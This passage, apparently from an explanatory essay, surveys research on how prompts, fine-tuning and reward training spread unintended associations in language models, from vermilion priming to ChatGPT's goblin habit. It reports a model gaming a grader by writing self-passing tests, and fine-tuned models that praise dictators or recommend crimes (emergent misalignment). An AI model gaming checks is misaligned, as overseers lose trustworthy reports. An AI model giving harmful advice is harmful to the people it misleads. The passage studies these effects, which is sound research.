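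*Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the second method on other tasks. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on two of the benchmarks. With the most misleading distractors, longer answers were less accurate for every model on every benchmark. These results extend the pattern to more tasks but have the same problem with cause and effect.

Gema and colleagues distinguish distraction by details from what they call overfitting to a familiar framing. One of their prompts mentions a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, but asks only how many rooms there are, which is one. Models often wrote that the question resembled the paradox and then started on the complicated calculation. In the sense used earlier, this is a shortcut rather than overfitting, because such a framing usually does accompany a hard problem, in new texts as well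 as in the training data.

When the researchers set the reasoning budget, adding irrelevant statements to these prompts tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. This separates the two failures, because more irrelevant details should lower accuracy if they were the only problem. The researchers think the extra statements made the famous paradox harder to recognise, so the models responded to the actual question. This matches the chameleon result, where a new setting also helped. A human reader might also find the question about rooms odd, but oddness alone wouldn't explain why extra statements make it easier.

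Longer reasoning can also strengthen an association that is merely plausible. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Several other models showed no clear trend. Including 8 or 16 examples of students with their real grades in the prompt largely corrected the problem.

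The same models kept their high accuracy on GSM-IC and other standard arithmetic tests as they reasoned for longer, and reasoning models did best on the altered puzzles, so these tests do not show that reasoning is harmful in general. Reasoning gives a model more chances both to interpret a question correctly and to use irrelevant details. The frontier models named in the maths and counting tests date from 2025 or earlier, so it is not clear how often their successors make these mistakes.

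### Irrelevant prompts that raise scores

An irrelevant cue can also make the right answer more likely. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions that are unrelated to a task but improve a model's score on it. A language model first wrote 24 such instructions, based on things like a persona, a ritual or a tone of voice. A filter rejected any that contained words related to the task, such as "calculate" and "number" for maths problems. The researchers tested the instructions on training questions, kept the best five and had the language model write 24 variations on them. They did this three times, chose the winner on a separate set of questions and measured its score on a third set.

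They compared the result with seven general-purpose prompts, such as one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and with PromptWizard, a program that searches for good instructions about the task itself. These are average scores over seven benchmarks:

| Model | Best general prompt | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
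| OLMo | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

Only the largest model did better with an unrelated prompt than with every alternative. The two smallest did no better with the unrelated prompts than with the best general one. The comparison with the general prompts is also uneven, because the researchers picked the unrelated prompt from dozens of candidates but did not tune the general prompts. PromptWizard is a fairer comparison because it also searches for a good prompt.

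The large gain for Qwen3.5-27B should be interpreted with caution. With the prompt for step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 33% on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, which is surprisingly low for its size and generation. Something about the set-up may have lowered the score, such as a limit on answer length or the way the program read the answers. An unrelated prompt that changed the style of the answers could then raise the score without improving the mathematics.

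Even so, the prompts clearly changed what the models did. When the researchers searched for prompts that made a model choose option A, prompts about the theme of being first worked better than directly telling it to always pick the first answer. Those prompts are somewhat related to the behaviour they produced, since "first" is associated with "A", much as yellow is with school buses. The prompts that raised scores are harder to explain this way. Batorski and colleagues think that each one exploits a peculiarity of a particular model and benchmark, but for Qwen3.5-27B, a single unrelated prompt used on all seven benchmarks scored 73.3%, as high as using a separate prompt for each. At least for that model, the benefit seems to come from something the benchmarks share, which again could be the form of the answer.

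## How fine-tuning spreads new content into unrelated contexts

The associations in earlier sections mostly came from patterns that recur across many training examples. Further training, on rewards or on ordinary text, can add new ones, and a single text may be enough. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on a short text that made odd claims about hurricanes and ended by linking the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model gave vermilion as a colour for sand, human skin and polluted water, writing that polluted water is often a muddy brown, "but it can also be vermilion".

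Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "priming" to mean that a newly trained word becomes more likely in contexts it was not trained on. A different group traced the "Elton John" error to its cues.

### The Outlandish dataset

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the 1,320 texts in their dataset, Outlandish. Each text has one of 12 keywords in its last sentence:

- colours: mauve, vermilion, purple
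- places: Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada
- jobs: nutritionist, electrician, teacher
- foods: ramen, haggis, spaghetti

Each keyword has 110 texts, ten of each of 11 kinds. The kinds include plain facts, dull stories, fantastical stories, outright falsehoods, and stories with their words in random order. One of the false texts describes a compass whose needle points to the nearest haggis.

The researchers inserted each text during a model's ordinary further training, either on instructions and answers or on Wikipedia. The model trained on batches of eight examples, and the text replaced one example in each of 20 or 40 consecutive batches. Each text had its own run, so testing the whole dataset on one model took 1,320 runs. The models were two sizes of Google's PaLM-2, its fine-tuned relative FLAN, Gemma-2B and Llama-7B, all small or old by current standards.

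After training, the researchers measured the keyword's probability in two places. One was its original position in the text. The other was the end of short prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". Two scores compare these probabilities with their values before training:

S_mem = P_after(*w* | *c*) / P_before(*w* | *c*)

S_prime = average over all *j* of [ P_after(*w* | *t*ⱼ) / P_before(*w* | *t*ⱼ) ]

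Here *w* is the keyword, *c* is the text leading up to it, and *t*ⱼ are the test prompts. S_mem is the memorisation score and S_prime is the priming score. Both equal 1 if training changed nothing.

An average of ratios can be misleading. Suppose the probability of "vermilion" rises from one in a hundred million to one in a hundred thousand after one prompt, and from 1% to 2% after another. The ratios are 1,000 and 2, so the priming score is 501, yet the model would almost never write "vermilion" after the first prompt. The geometric mean of the ratios would be about 45.

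As a check, Sun and colleagues used texts with four of the 12 keywords, let PaLM-2 write ten tokens after each test prompt, and counted how often the keyword appeared. The keyword appeared more often, following the same pattern as the score, and displaced continuations that the model had previously favoured, such as "gray" for sand. So priming does more than make very unlikely words slightly less unlikely, although a particular score doesn't show how often the model would write the word.

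### What predicts priming

The researchers tested whether eight properties of the texts, including length, readability and the model's overall loss on the text, predicted priming. The best predictor was the keyword's probability in the text before training. Training on a text where "vermilion" is a surprising last word spreads the word widely, but it hardly spreads if it was already fairly likely there. The threshold was a probability of about one in a thousand. The researchers read it off their plots rather than deriving it from a theory, but it appeared in all the model families they tested.

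The pattern holds even among the 110 texts that share a keyword. These texts also share the keyword's starting probabilities after the test prompts, so the differences among them must come from the text around the keyword. A rare word such as "vermilion" could have large ratios just because it starts with a low probability, but that can't explain differences among texts with the same keyword.

This pattern appears after little training. In one experiment, the researchers inserted a text into PaLM-2's training data only once every 20 batches, or one example in 160. After three presentations, texts with surprising keywords caused more priming than texts with less surprising ones. When the researchers inserted two texts with different themes into one training run, each caused as much priming as it did alone.

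Priming is much weaker when the test prompt has a different theme. Training on the joy text makes the model much more likely to describe sand as "vermilion", but raises the word's probability far less in a sentence about countries or jobs.

The link with prior probability also became much weaker when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, although it remained for some keywords, such as "electrician". Text in the prompt still influences the output, since any word in a prompt tends to become more likely. The comparison is uneven, because the prompt introduced the text as a strange but true story and asked for strange consequences, a request that the training runs did not contain.

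### Is priming a by-product of memorising?

A surprising keyword needs a larger change before the model can reproduce the text. Raising its probability to nearly 1 is a 100,000-fold increase from one in 100,000, but only a tenfold increase from one in ten. As in the formula given earlier for the first training step, each step pushes the keyword's logit up in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is its current probability. At the start, this push is only slightly stronger for a keyword at one in 100,000 (0.99999) than for one at one in a thousand (0.999). But the more surprising keyword keeps getting a strong push for longer, and some of that might carry over to other prompts.

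If so, the priming score should rise together with the memorisation score during training. Sun and colleagues compared the two scores over the first five steps and found that they rose together in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma. Architecture doesn't seem to explain the difference, because FLAN has the same architecture as PaLM-2 but showed a significantly weaker, or at least different, link. The researchers say the mechanism is still unknown.

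### Two ways to reduce it

If a surprising keyword causes priming, rewriting the text to make the keyword less surprising should reduce it. In Sun and colleagues' stepping-stone method, a language model rewrites the text so that an explanation and a closely related word come before the keyword. For example, one text claims that the main colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version says that the banana is not yellow but "a bright red-orange color, more accurately described as vermilion". The claim is the same, but the earlier phrase "red-orange" makes "vermilion" a much more likely continuation.

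The researchers applied this rewriting to the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming, 48 in all. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorised the original texts. Some of the fall could be chance, since the texts were the most extreme and extreme measurements tend to be less extreme when repeated. But two other kinds of rewriting, rewording with shuffled sentences and spelling out a text's consequences, reduced priming less, which supports the explanation based on surprise.

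However, the score counts only the keyword. The rewritten text spreads the surprise over several words, so the model might now give "red-orange" as a colour for sand, which the score would not count. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the measure to synonyms and related terms.

They found the other remedy by accident. Earlier work had shown that a small share of the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights can be enough to preserve what it learned. Sun and colleagues confirmed this by keeping only the largest 15% of the changes, which preserved both memorisation and priming. When they kept a slice of smaller changes instead, priming fell. So they tried the reverse of the usual procedure:

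1. Train on the text as usual, here for 20 steps.
2. Subtract the old value of each weight from its new value.
3. Within each group of weights, undo the largest 8% of these changes and keep the rest.

In PaLM-2, this cut the priming score by a median of 96%, while memorisation stayed largely intact and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. The reduction was about 70% in Gemma and 50% in Llama. Undoing only the largest 4% of changes had a mild effect in PaLM-2.

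Nobody has explained why this works, but it shows that a model can learn the text without most of its spread into unrelated contexts. Learning and spread must depend partly on different changes to the weights, even in PaLM-2, where they normally increase together.

### Edited facts in answers to other questions

In model editing, developers change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, for example to update an outdated fact. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, found that the model then also gives the new answer to other questions, where it doesn't belong. A model edited to name Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended.

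The table shows how much probability, on average, edited versions of GPT-J, an older open model, assigned to the new answer on questions where it couldn't be right. It includes one example of each kind of question. ROME and MEMIT identify the weights that seem to store a fact, then change them.

| Question after the edit | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEMIT | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 0.3% | 42.5% | 25.8% | 41.0% |
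| When was Microsoft founded? | 0.6% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 54.2% |
| Who is the founder of Amazon? | 0.3% | 56.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| The Amazon question, after a sentence stating the edited fact | 4.6% | 77.4% | 18.3% | 26.1% |

ROME and MEMIT mostly attach the new answer to the subject, so any question about Microsoft makes "Steve Jobs" likely, but a question about another company's founder hardly does. Ordinary fine-tuning also attaches it to the relation, so "Steve Jobs" becomes a likely answer for the founder of Amazon too. In the last row, even the unedited model gives the name a probability of 4.6%, presumably because the name is in the prompt, and editing adds to this effect.

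The edits do teach the model something it can use. On the questions about colleges, ROME raised the probability of the correct new answer from 5.2% to 18.0%, though the name itself was still more than twice as likely as that answer.

Zhang and colleagues call this "Editing Overfit" and attribute it to training on one direct link between a prompt and an answer. It is not clearly overfitting in the sense used earlier. Fresh examples from the same source would be rewordings of the edited question, and the researchers discount the milder results of two other methods because those edits did not carry over well to rewordings. The stronger edits go wrong because too small a part of the question is enough to trigger the new answer.

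Standard remedies for overfitting, such as limiting the size of the weight changes or adding varied examples, did not solve the problem. An unedited model can often reason correctly with a new fact if the prompt states it, so the researchers trained the edited model to process the fact in a similar way, which worked better. With ROME, this cut the probability of the new answer from 41.0% to 11.1% on the questions about colleges and from 54.2% to 10.2% on other questions about the same subject.

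### New facts can disrupt old ones

Learning new facts can also make a model worse at recalling facts it already knew. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, field of study and university. They trained a small Qwen model on the biographies of 2,000 of these people. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about known people, but the questions about one attribute covered only the 1,000 people the model had never seen. The model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for known people outside the fine-tuning data. Its accuracy on real facts from Wikidata, a public database, also fell.

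The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording. The researchers made variants of each reasoning task that differed from the original in wording, meaning or both. Then they compared training on unknown facts with training on known ones:

| Test task, compared with the training task | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| The same task | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 16.6% |
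| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9% |

This is also relevant to priming. Sun and colleagues found that "vermilion" spreads mostly to prompts about colours. This suggests that it spreads by meaning, but shared wording could also explain it, because the text about joy and the test prompts about colours both contain the words "the color". Prompts about countries differ in both wording and meaning, so they don't show which one matters. However, Dang and colleagues measured lost accuracy, not the appearance of a particular new word, so their result may not apply to priming.

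The researchers trace the damage to attention. After training on unknown facts, the model paid less attention to the person's name and therefore more to the rest of the question. This makes sense if the questions share the same wording and the names are unfamiliar, because an unfamiliar name provides little information. When the researchers added a penalty for changing the output of the attention layers, accuracy recovered substantially on questions about the same attribute and on the Wikidata questions. However, attention to the name fell even further on the Wikidata questions, so loss of attention to the name can't be the whole explanation.

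The model had retained most of the old facts. When known facts made up the last 20% of the training data, its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. The same examples helped less when the researchers shuffled them among the unknown ones. Accuracy also recovered on attributes that the final examples did not cover, so the model was not simply relearning the answers.

### A trace on unrelated text

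When every training example shares a topic, the model can lower its loss by always favouring that topic. It doesn't need to learn when the topic is appropriate, because it is appropriate in every training example. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found signs of this in 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice.

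Researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on ordinary web text and compared their internal states at the first five tokens. The average difference contained information about the fine-tuning data, even though the web text was unrelated to that data. When the researchers added this difference to the internal states of a model trained to love cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee". Another language model, given these results and allowed five questions to each pair of models, identified at least the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

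Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. To test this, they reset the part of the internal state that carried the trace to its value in the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions of ordinary text got better in two of them. The trace therefore helps with the narrow data and usually hurts elsewhere, but a shortcut, such as a constant bias towards baking, would have the same effect. A shortcut would help just as much with new texts about baking, but the test did not include new texts from the same source, so it can't distinguish a shortcut from overfitting.

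Mixing in ordinary text greatly reduced the trace, even at one ordinary example for every ten narrow ones. In the Llama model, though, it also weakened the false facts the training was supposed to teach. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a surprising keyword still spread even though seven of every eight examples were ordinary text.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can spread behaviour as well as words. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with human values or the developers' intentions.

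*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned to use outdated names for birds also behaved as if it were the 19th century when the topic wasn't birds. For example, it named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

Unlike a model's description of water as vermilion, these results could follow from a reasonable inference. Someone who uses old bird names may be a modern writer with one odd habit or a 19th-century writer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model initially assigns probabilities of 99% to an ordinary modern writer, 0.4% to a modern writer who uses old bird names, and 0.6% to a 19th-century writer. The old bird names in the training data rule out the ordinary writer, so by Bayes' rule the other two probabilities become 40% and 60%.

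Both remaining explanations predict the old names equally well, so more bird names would not change the odds between them. This is another case of underspecification, and whether the change is narrow or broad depends on what the model learned earlier. Gradient descent doesn't calculate these odds explicitly, but it may produce a similar result.

A control experiment on the insecure code supports this view. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, which gave an innocent reason for writing it.

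The same paper reports that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data act on one small set of directions that already existed in the model's internal states before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Pushing the original model's states along them, without fine-tuning it, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. On this account, fine-tuning strengthens a type of character, or persona, that the model could already imitate.

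### Similarity to the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against this picture of a general change of character. They fine-tuned models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or bad advice and tested them on 822 prompts from real users. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's internal state was from its average state on the fine-tuning prompts. A language model then rated how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 in the fine-tuned models, compared with −0.07 in the original models.

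The −0.73 figure overstates how predictable single answers are, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged them in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that gave the best result. But the trend appeared in all 12 combinations of model and dataset and across many layers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, likewise found that misalignment is uneven across questions and that a model's internal states before fine-tuning can predict the pattern.

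The format of the training data also affects how much misalignment spreads. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, and similarly reformatted a set of odd aesthetic preferences. Changing the format while keeping the content cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. If misalignment spread through an inference about the writer's character, format should have a smaller effect than this, although advice is also a more natural setting in which to show bad intentions.

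Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with a stable character. They added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, which leaves its meaning almost unchanged. Depending on the tokens, the harmfulness score for the same question varied by about 50 to 75 points on a 100-point scale. Each score was an average of 30 answers, so random variation between answers does not explain the differences.

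Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. The correlation with distance averaged −0.75 for four models fine-tuned on insecure code and only −0.08 for the same models with the evil prompt. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of an evil persona. However, the correlations with the evil prompt varied widely, from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. A persona could also be easier to trigger with prompts that resemble the training data, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

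The two papers conflict over whether all such models share one internal direction. Li and colleagues took a direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy of the same model trained instead on bad medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. The directions are therefore not interchangeable, at least when the training data differ this much in format.

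### Too much training?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, offer another explanation. They reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. To separate emergent misalignment from the general effects of fine-tuning, they compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both training runs, which differed only in random seed. Three others did so in just one run.

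This seems to conflict with the harmful answers that Li and colleagues found in much smaller models. Part of the difference may be that Li and colleagues did not subtract the effect of fine-tuning on secure code in their main analysis. The two groups also used different prompts and rated the answers differently.

In the runs that produced broad misalignment, the models had acquired an average of 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before the misalignment became measurable. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, stopping after 8 of the 40 steps preserved 93.3% of the skill and avoided the misalignment.

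Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect an artefact of overtraining. The models went through the data only once, so this isn't overfitting through repetition. The misalignment grew while they were still learning from new examples from the same source. We also can't tell from the timing whether the change is an inference, because a model could first learn the narrow task and later settle on a broader explanation that fits it equally well.

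### Association or inference?

The best way to distinguish the two explanations is to test whether the effect depends on the meaning of the data or its surface features. If the model is making an inference, the effect should change when the meaning changes and stay much the same when only the wording does.

By this test, priming looks like an association. The stepping-stone version of the banana text makes the same false claim as the original, so it should support the same conclusions about a world with vermilion bananas, but it causes much less priming. If priming were a reasonable inference, it would also be odd for it to disappear when one undoes the largest 8% of the weight changes, since the model still remembers the text that supports it. A model that answers "Steve Jobs" to a question about colleges is not making a reasonable inference either, because no belief about who founded Microsoft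 implies that a person is a college.

Someone shown only the training examples with the bird names might well guess that the text is from the 19th century. The result is unwanted because the developer meant to change only the names, but nothing in the examples indicated that limit.

Emergent misalignment has features of both inference and association. It depends on the stated purpose of the code, which suggests an inference, since saying the code is for a security course changes what the model can infer about its writer. It also depends on format and on a few random tokens, which suggests an association with surface features of the training data. The framing experiment is not decisive, because mentioning a security course also changes the training prompts. The model may have tied its bad behaviour to prompts about courses, in which case ordinary questions might not trigger it. Testing the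 model on harmless questions that also mention a security course would help distinguish these explanations.

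## How a reward spread creature words through ChatGPT

Training on rewards can also spread an unwanted habit. The best-documented case in a deployed product is ChatGPT's use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, which increased after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Futurism's *OpenAI Strangely Concerned About Goblins* includes a user's example of GPT-5.5 describing a bug fix as a "goblin with a flashlight". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traced much of the habit to a reward for sounding nerdy.

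### How a reward changes what a model writes

A reward model is a program that scores answers. Developers often train it on pairs of answers, adjusting it until the preferred answer in each pair scores higher. In a simple design, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in a language model's internal state after it has processed the answer. If only the weights of this sum change, one training step on a pair changes the score of any other answer in proportion to

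*h* · (*h*_better − *h*_worse)

Here each *h* is the internal state for one answer, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses this case and notes that the change in reward depends on an answer only through its internal state. So if the training pairs favour playful answers over dry ones, an answer about goblins may also score higher, even if no pair mentions goblins, because its internal state resembles that of other playful answers. OpenAI has not said how its Nerdy reward worked, and a language model scoring answers against written criteria could develop the same preference.

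In a basic version of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training changes the logit of token *k*, at each position in an answer, in proportion to

(*r* − *r̄*) × (1[*y* = *k*] − *p*(*k*))

where *r* is the answer's score, *r̄* is the average score, and *y* is the token the model wrote. The second factor is the same as in next-token training. The first applies to the whole answer, so every word in a high-scoring answer gets a push upwards, whether or not it contributed to the score.

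For a single choice between using a word and leaving it out, the average push toward the word is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*, where *p* is the word's current probability and *d* is how much higher answers score with the word than without it. If *d* = 1, the push is about 0.001 when *p* is 0.1% and 0.09 when *p* is 10%. A rare habit therefore grows slowly at first and faster as it becomes common.

### From GPT-5.1 to the Nerdy personality

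The investigation began with complaints that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look alarming at the time. They are relative, and OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates.

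OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may be older than GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blog, reports that "gremlin" first appeared in its author's chats on 23 November 2024, in a response from GPT-4o. However, one person's chats can't establish a trend, and people use the word too.

References to creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added a system prompt to their conversations. The one for "Nerdy" described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore proportional to

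- 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7 with Nerdy
- 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34 without it

Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 78 times as many mentions per response under Nerdy. If we treat mentions per response as probabilities, the association strength is ln 78, or about 4.4.

Some of this gap probably has causes other than the reward. A request for playful language probably produces some mentions of goblins by itself, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more often. OpenAI argues that an internet trend would have spread the word more evenly, but a trend among nerdy writers could also have concentrated it in this way. Isolating the prompt's effect would require giving the same model the same questions with and without the prompt.

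### The reward audit

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

If creature words had no effect on the reward, answers containing them would score higher in about half of the datasets. But OpenAI did not report how many datasets it checked or how large the differences were. Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful throughout, and that playfulness may have raised their scores. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again would show whether the word itself had an effect.

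Either way, reinforcement learning would make goblins more common, because rewarding an answer reinforces the words in it. The difference matters more for the remedy, because if the reward favours whimsy in general, removing one word may just lead to overuse of another. The company did find that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, although most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

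### Why the habit appeared without the prompt

The company applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But it found that as creature words became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the prompt.

If training triples the rate of "goblin" both with and without the Nerdy prompt, both log-probabilities rise by ln 3, or about 1.1, and the gap between them stays the same. In the additive model, the word's baseline has risen, but the link between Nerdy and goblins is no stronger. Unlike in semantic leakage, the original cue was an instruction about style, and the habit it helped create later appeared even without that instruction.

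This can happen because the same weights produce the answers in both settings. The Nerdy reward never scored other conversations, so it did not train the model to keep creature words out of them.

The type of behaviour matters too. A goblin metaphor fits into an answer on almost any subject, so the effects of training on different questions can add up, whereas the facts in a good answer change from question to question. The noise token in the recall task had the same advantage. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) similarly found that, in a toy model of reinforcement learning, an exploit rewarded on every prompt had a consistent effect across prompts, while the measured consistency of the correct answers was close to zero (+0.03).

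The transfer in ChatGPT is an inference from two parallel trends. Something else in the same training run, such as another reward or new data, could have caused both. OpenAI has not reported results from a control model trained identically but without the Nerdy reward.

### Goblins in a controlled experiment

The closest thing to such a control comes from outside the company. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on answers that mentioned goblins in response to ordinary requests. In one training example, the assistant quotes "the ancient wisdom of the goblins" when asked for the time in Perth. The researchers used the same system prompt in all of a model's training examples, then tested the model under many others.

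When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the habit of mentioning goblins spread widely to other prompts. The model mentioned them in 56.0% of its answers under the training prompt and in 39.4% under others. When the researchers trained with the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt instead, the habit mostly stayed with that prompt, and the gap was 61.9 percentage points.

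At first sight, this counts against OpenAI's account. However, these models had no goblin habit to begin with, and ChatGPT probably did. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on goblins without a system prompt before training it under a specific one. These are the averages over three such prompts:

| Goblin training | Mentions under the specific prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
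|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without one, then under the specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

In the last row, the second round of training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%, although it never used those prompts. So training under a narrow prompt can strengthen a habit under other prompts too, if the model already has that habit in ordinary conversation. This fits the parallel rise in ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's initial rate must have been far below 46%.

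Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to a default persona that influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. They measured how far each training prompt moved the model's average internal state from its state without a system prompt. The further the prompt moved it, the more the trained behaviour tended to stay confined to that prompt. Across 15 prompts and four behaviours, the correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation varied between behaviours, and the researchers warn against using the distance to predict how far a particular behaviour will spread.

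The goblin experiments trained models on example answers, but the same paper also trained a model with a reward. Qwen3-4B solved programming problems under a prompt that called it an expert Python programmer, and a loophole in the grader let a program pass automatically by defining its own test. After training, the model gave a wrong solution with a self-passing test 49.8% of the time under that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. All of these rates were zero before training. This is good evidence that a rewarded behaviour can spread beyond the prompt used in training, at least in a small model. However, a loophole that earns full marks on any problem is a much stronger incentive than a slight preference for goblins.

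Other research shows that rewarding a model in one setting can worsen its behaviour in another. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) built models that could behave in either of two ways, each marked by a name such as Alice or Bob. Reinforcement learning on one kind of task reduced performance on the other, in some versions to zero in every run. The researchers designed the models to fail this way, so the results show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

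### The loop through reused outputs

Reinforcement learning may not have been the only route. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI describes a loop:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word.
3. The word becomes more common in the answers the model writes during training.
4. Developers use some of these answers as fine-tuning examples.
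5. The next model learns the word from the examples and writes it more readily.

The company found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which supports the fourth step. However, the company did not say how much the examples raised the rate.

Training a model on reused answers makes it mention goblins more often only if those answers contain more goblins than the model would otherwise write in that setting. If 1% of the answers mention a goblin, the model will tend towards 1%, just as Tülu 3 matched the frequency of "I hope it is correct" in its data.

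That could happen if answers from the Nerdy setting are reused for training without their system prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 7.8% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of other answers mention a goblin. If one reused answer in ten comes from Nerdy, about 0.87% of the new examples mention one. The next model would then learn to mention goblins in ordinary conversations almost nine times as often as the old one did. OpenAI has not said whether it reused Nerdy answers without their prompt. Selecting the answers with a reward that gives higher scores to answers that mention goblins would have a similar effect. Even a few examples might matter, given how readily a surprising word spreads after training on a single text.

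### Measurements from outside OpenAI

OpenAI released none of the data behind its figures, so outsiders can check only whether the habit existed. Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, published a plot of creature words in the GPT models' answers over time. According to Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’*, Arena confirmed that GPT-5.5 used such words more. Arena gave the model no instruction against mentioning creatures, and GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality. Arena's finding independently supports the claim that the habit outlasted the Nerdy prompt, though it can't show which reward caused it.

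*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports a smaller test that found almost no evidence of this spread. The test asked five GPT models four questions, ten times each. When asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. None of these three models mentioned goblins when asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The author interpreted the results as evidence against an effect of training on human feedback, but added a note conceding the point when OpenAI's explanation appeared.

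Ten runs are too few for this purpose. If a model mentions goblins in one answer in a hundred, ten answers will contain none about 90% of the time. Most of the questions also asked for a single word, but the habit involved metaphors in longer explanations.

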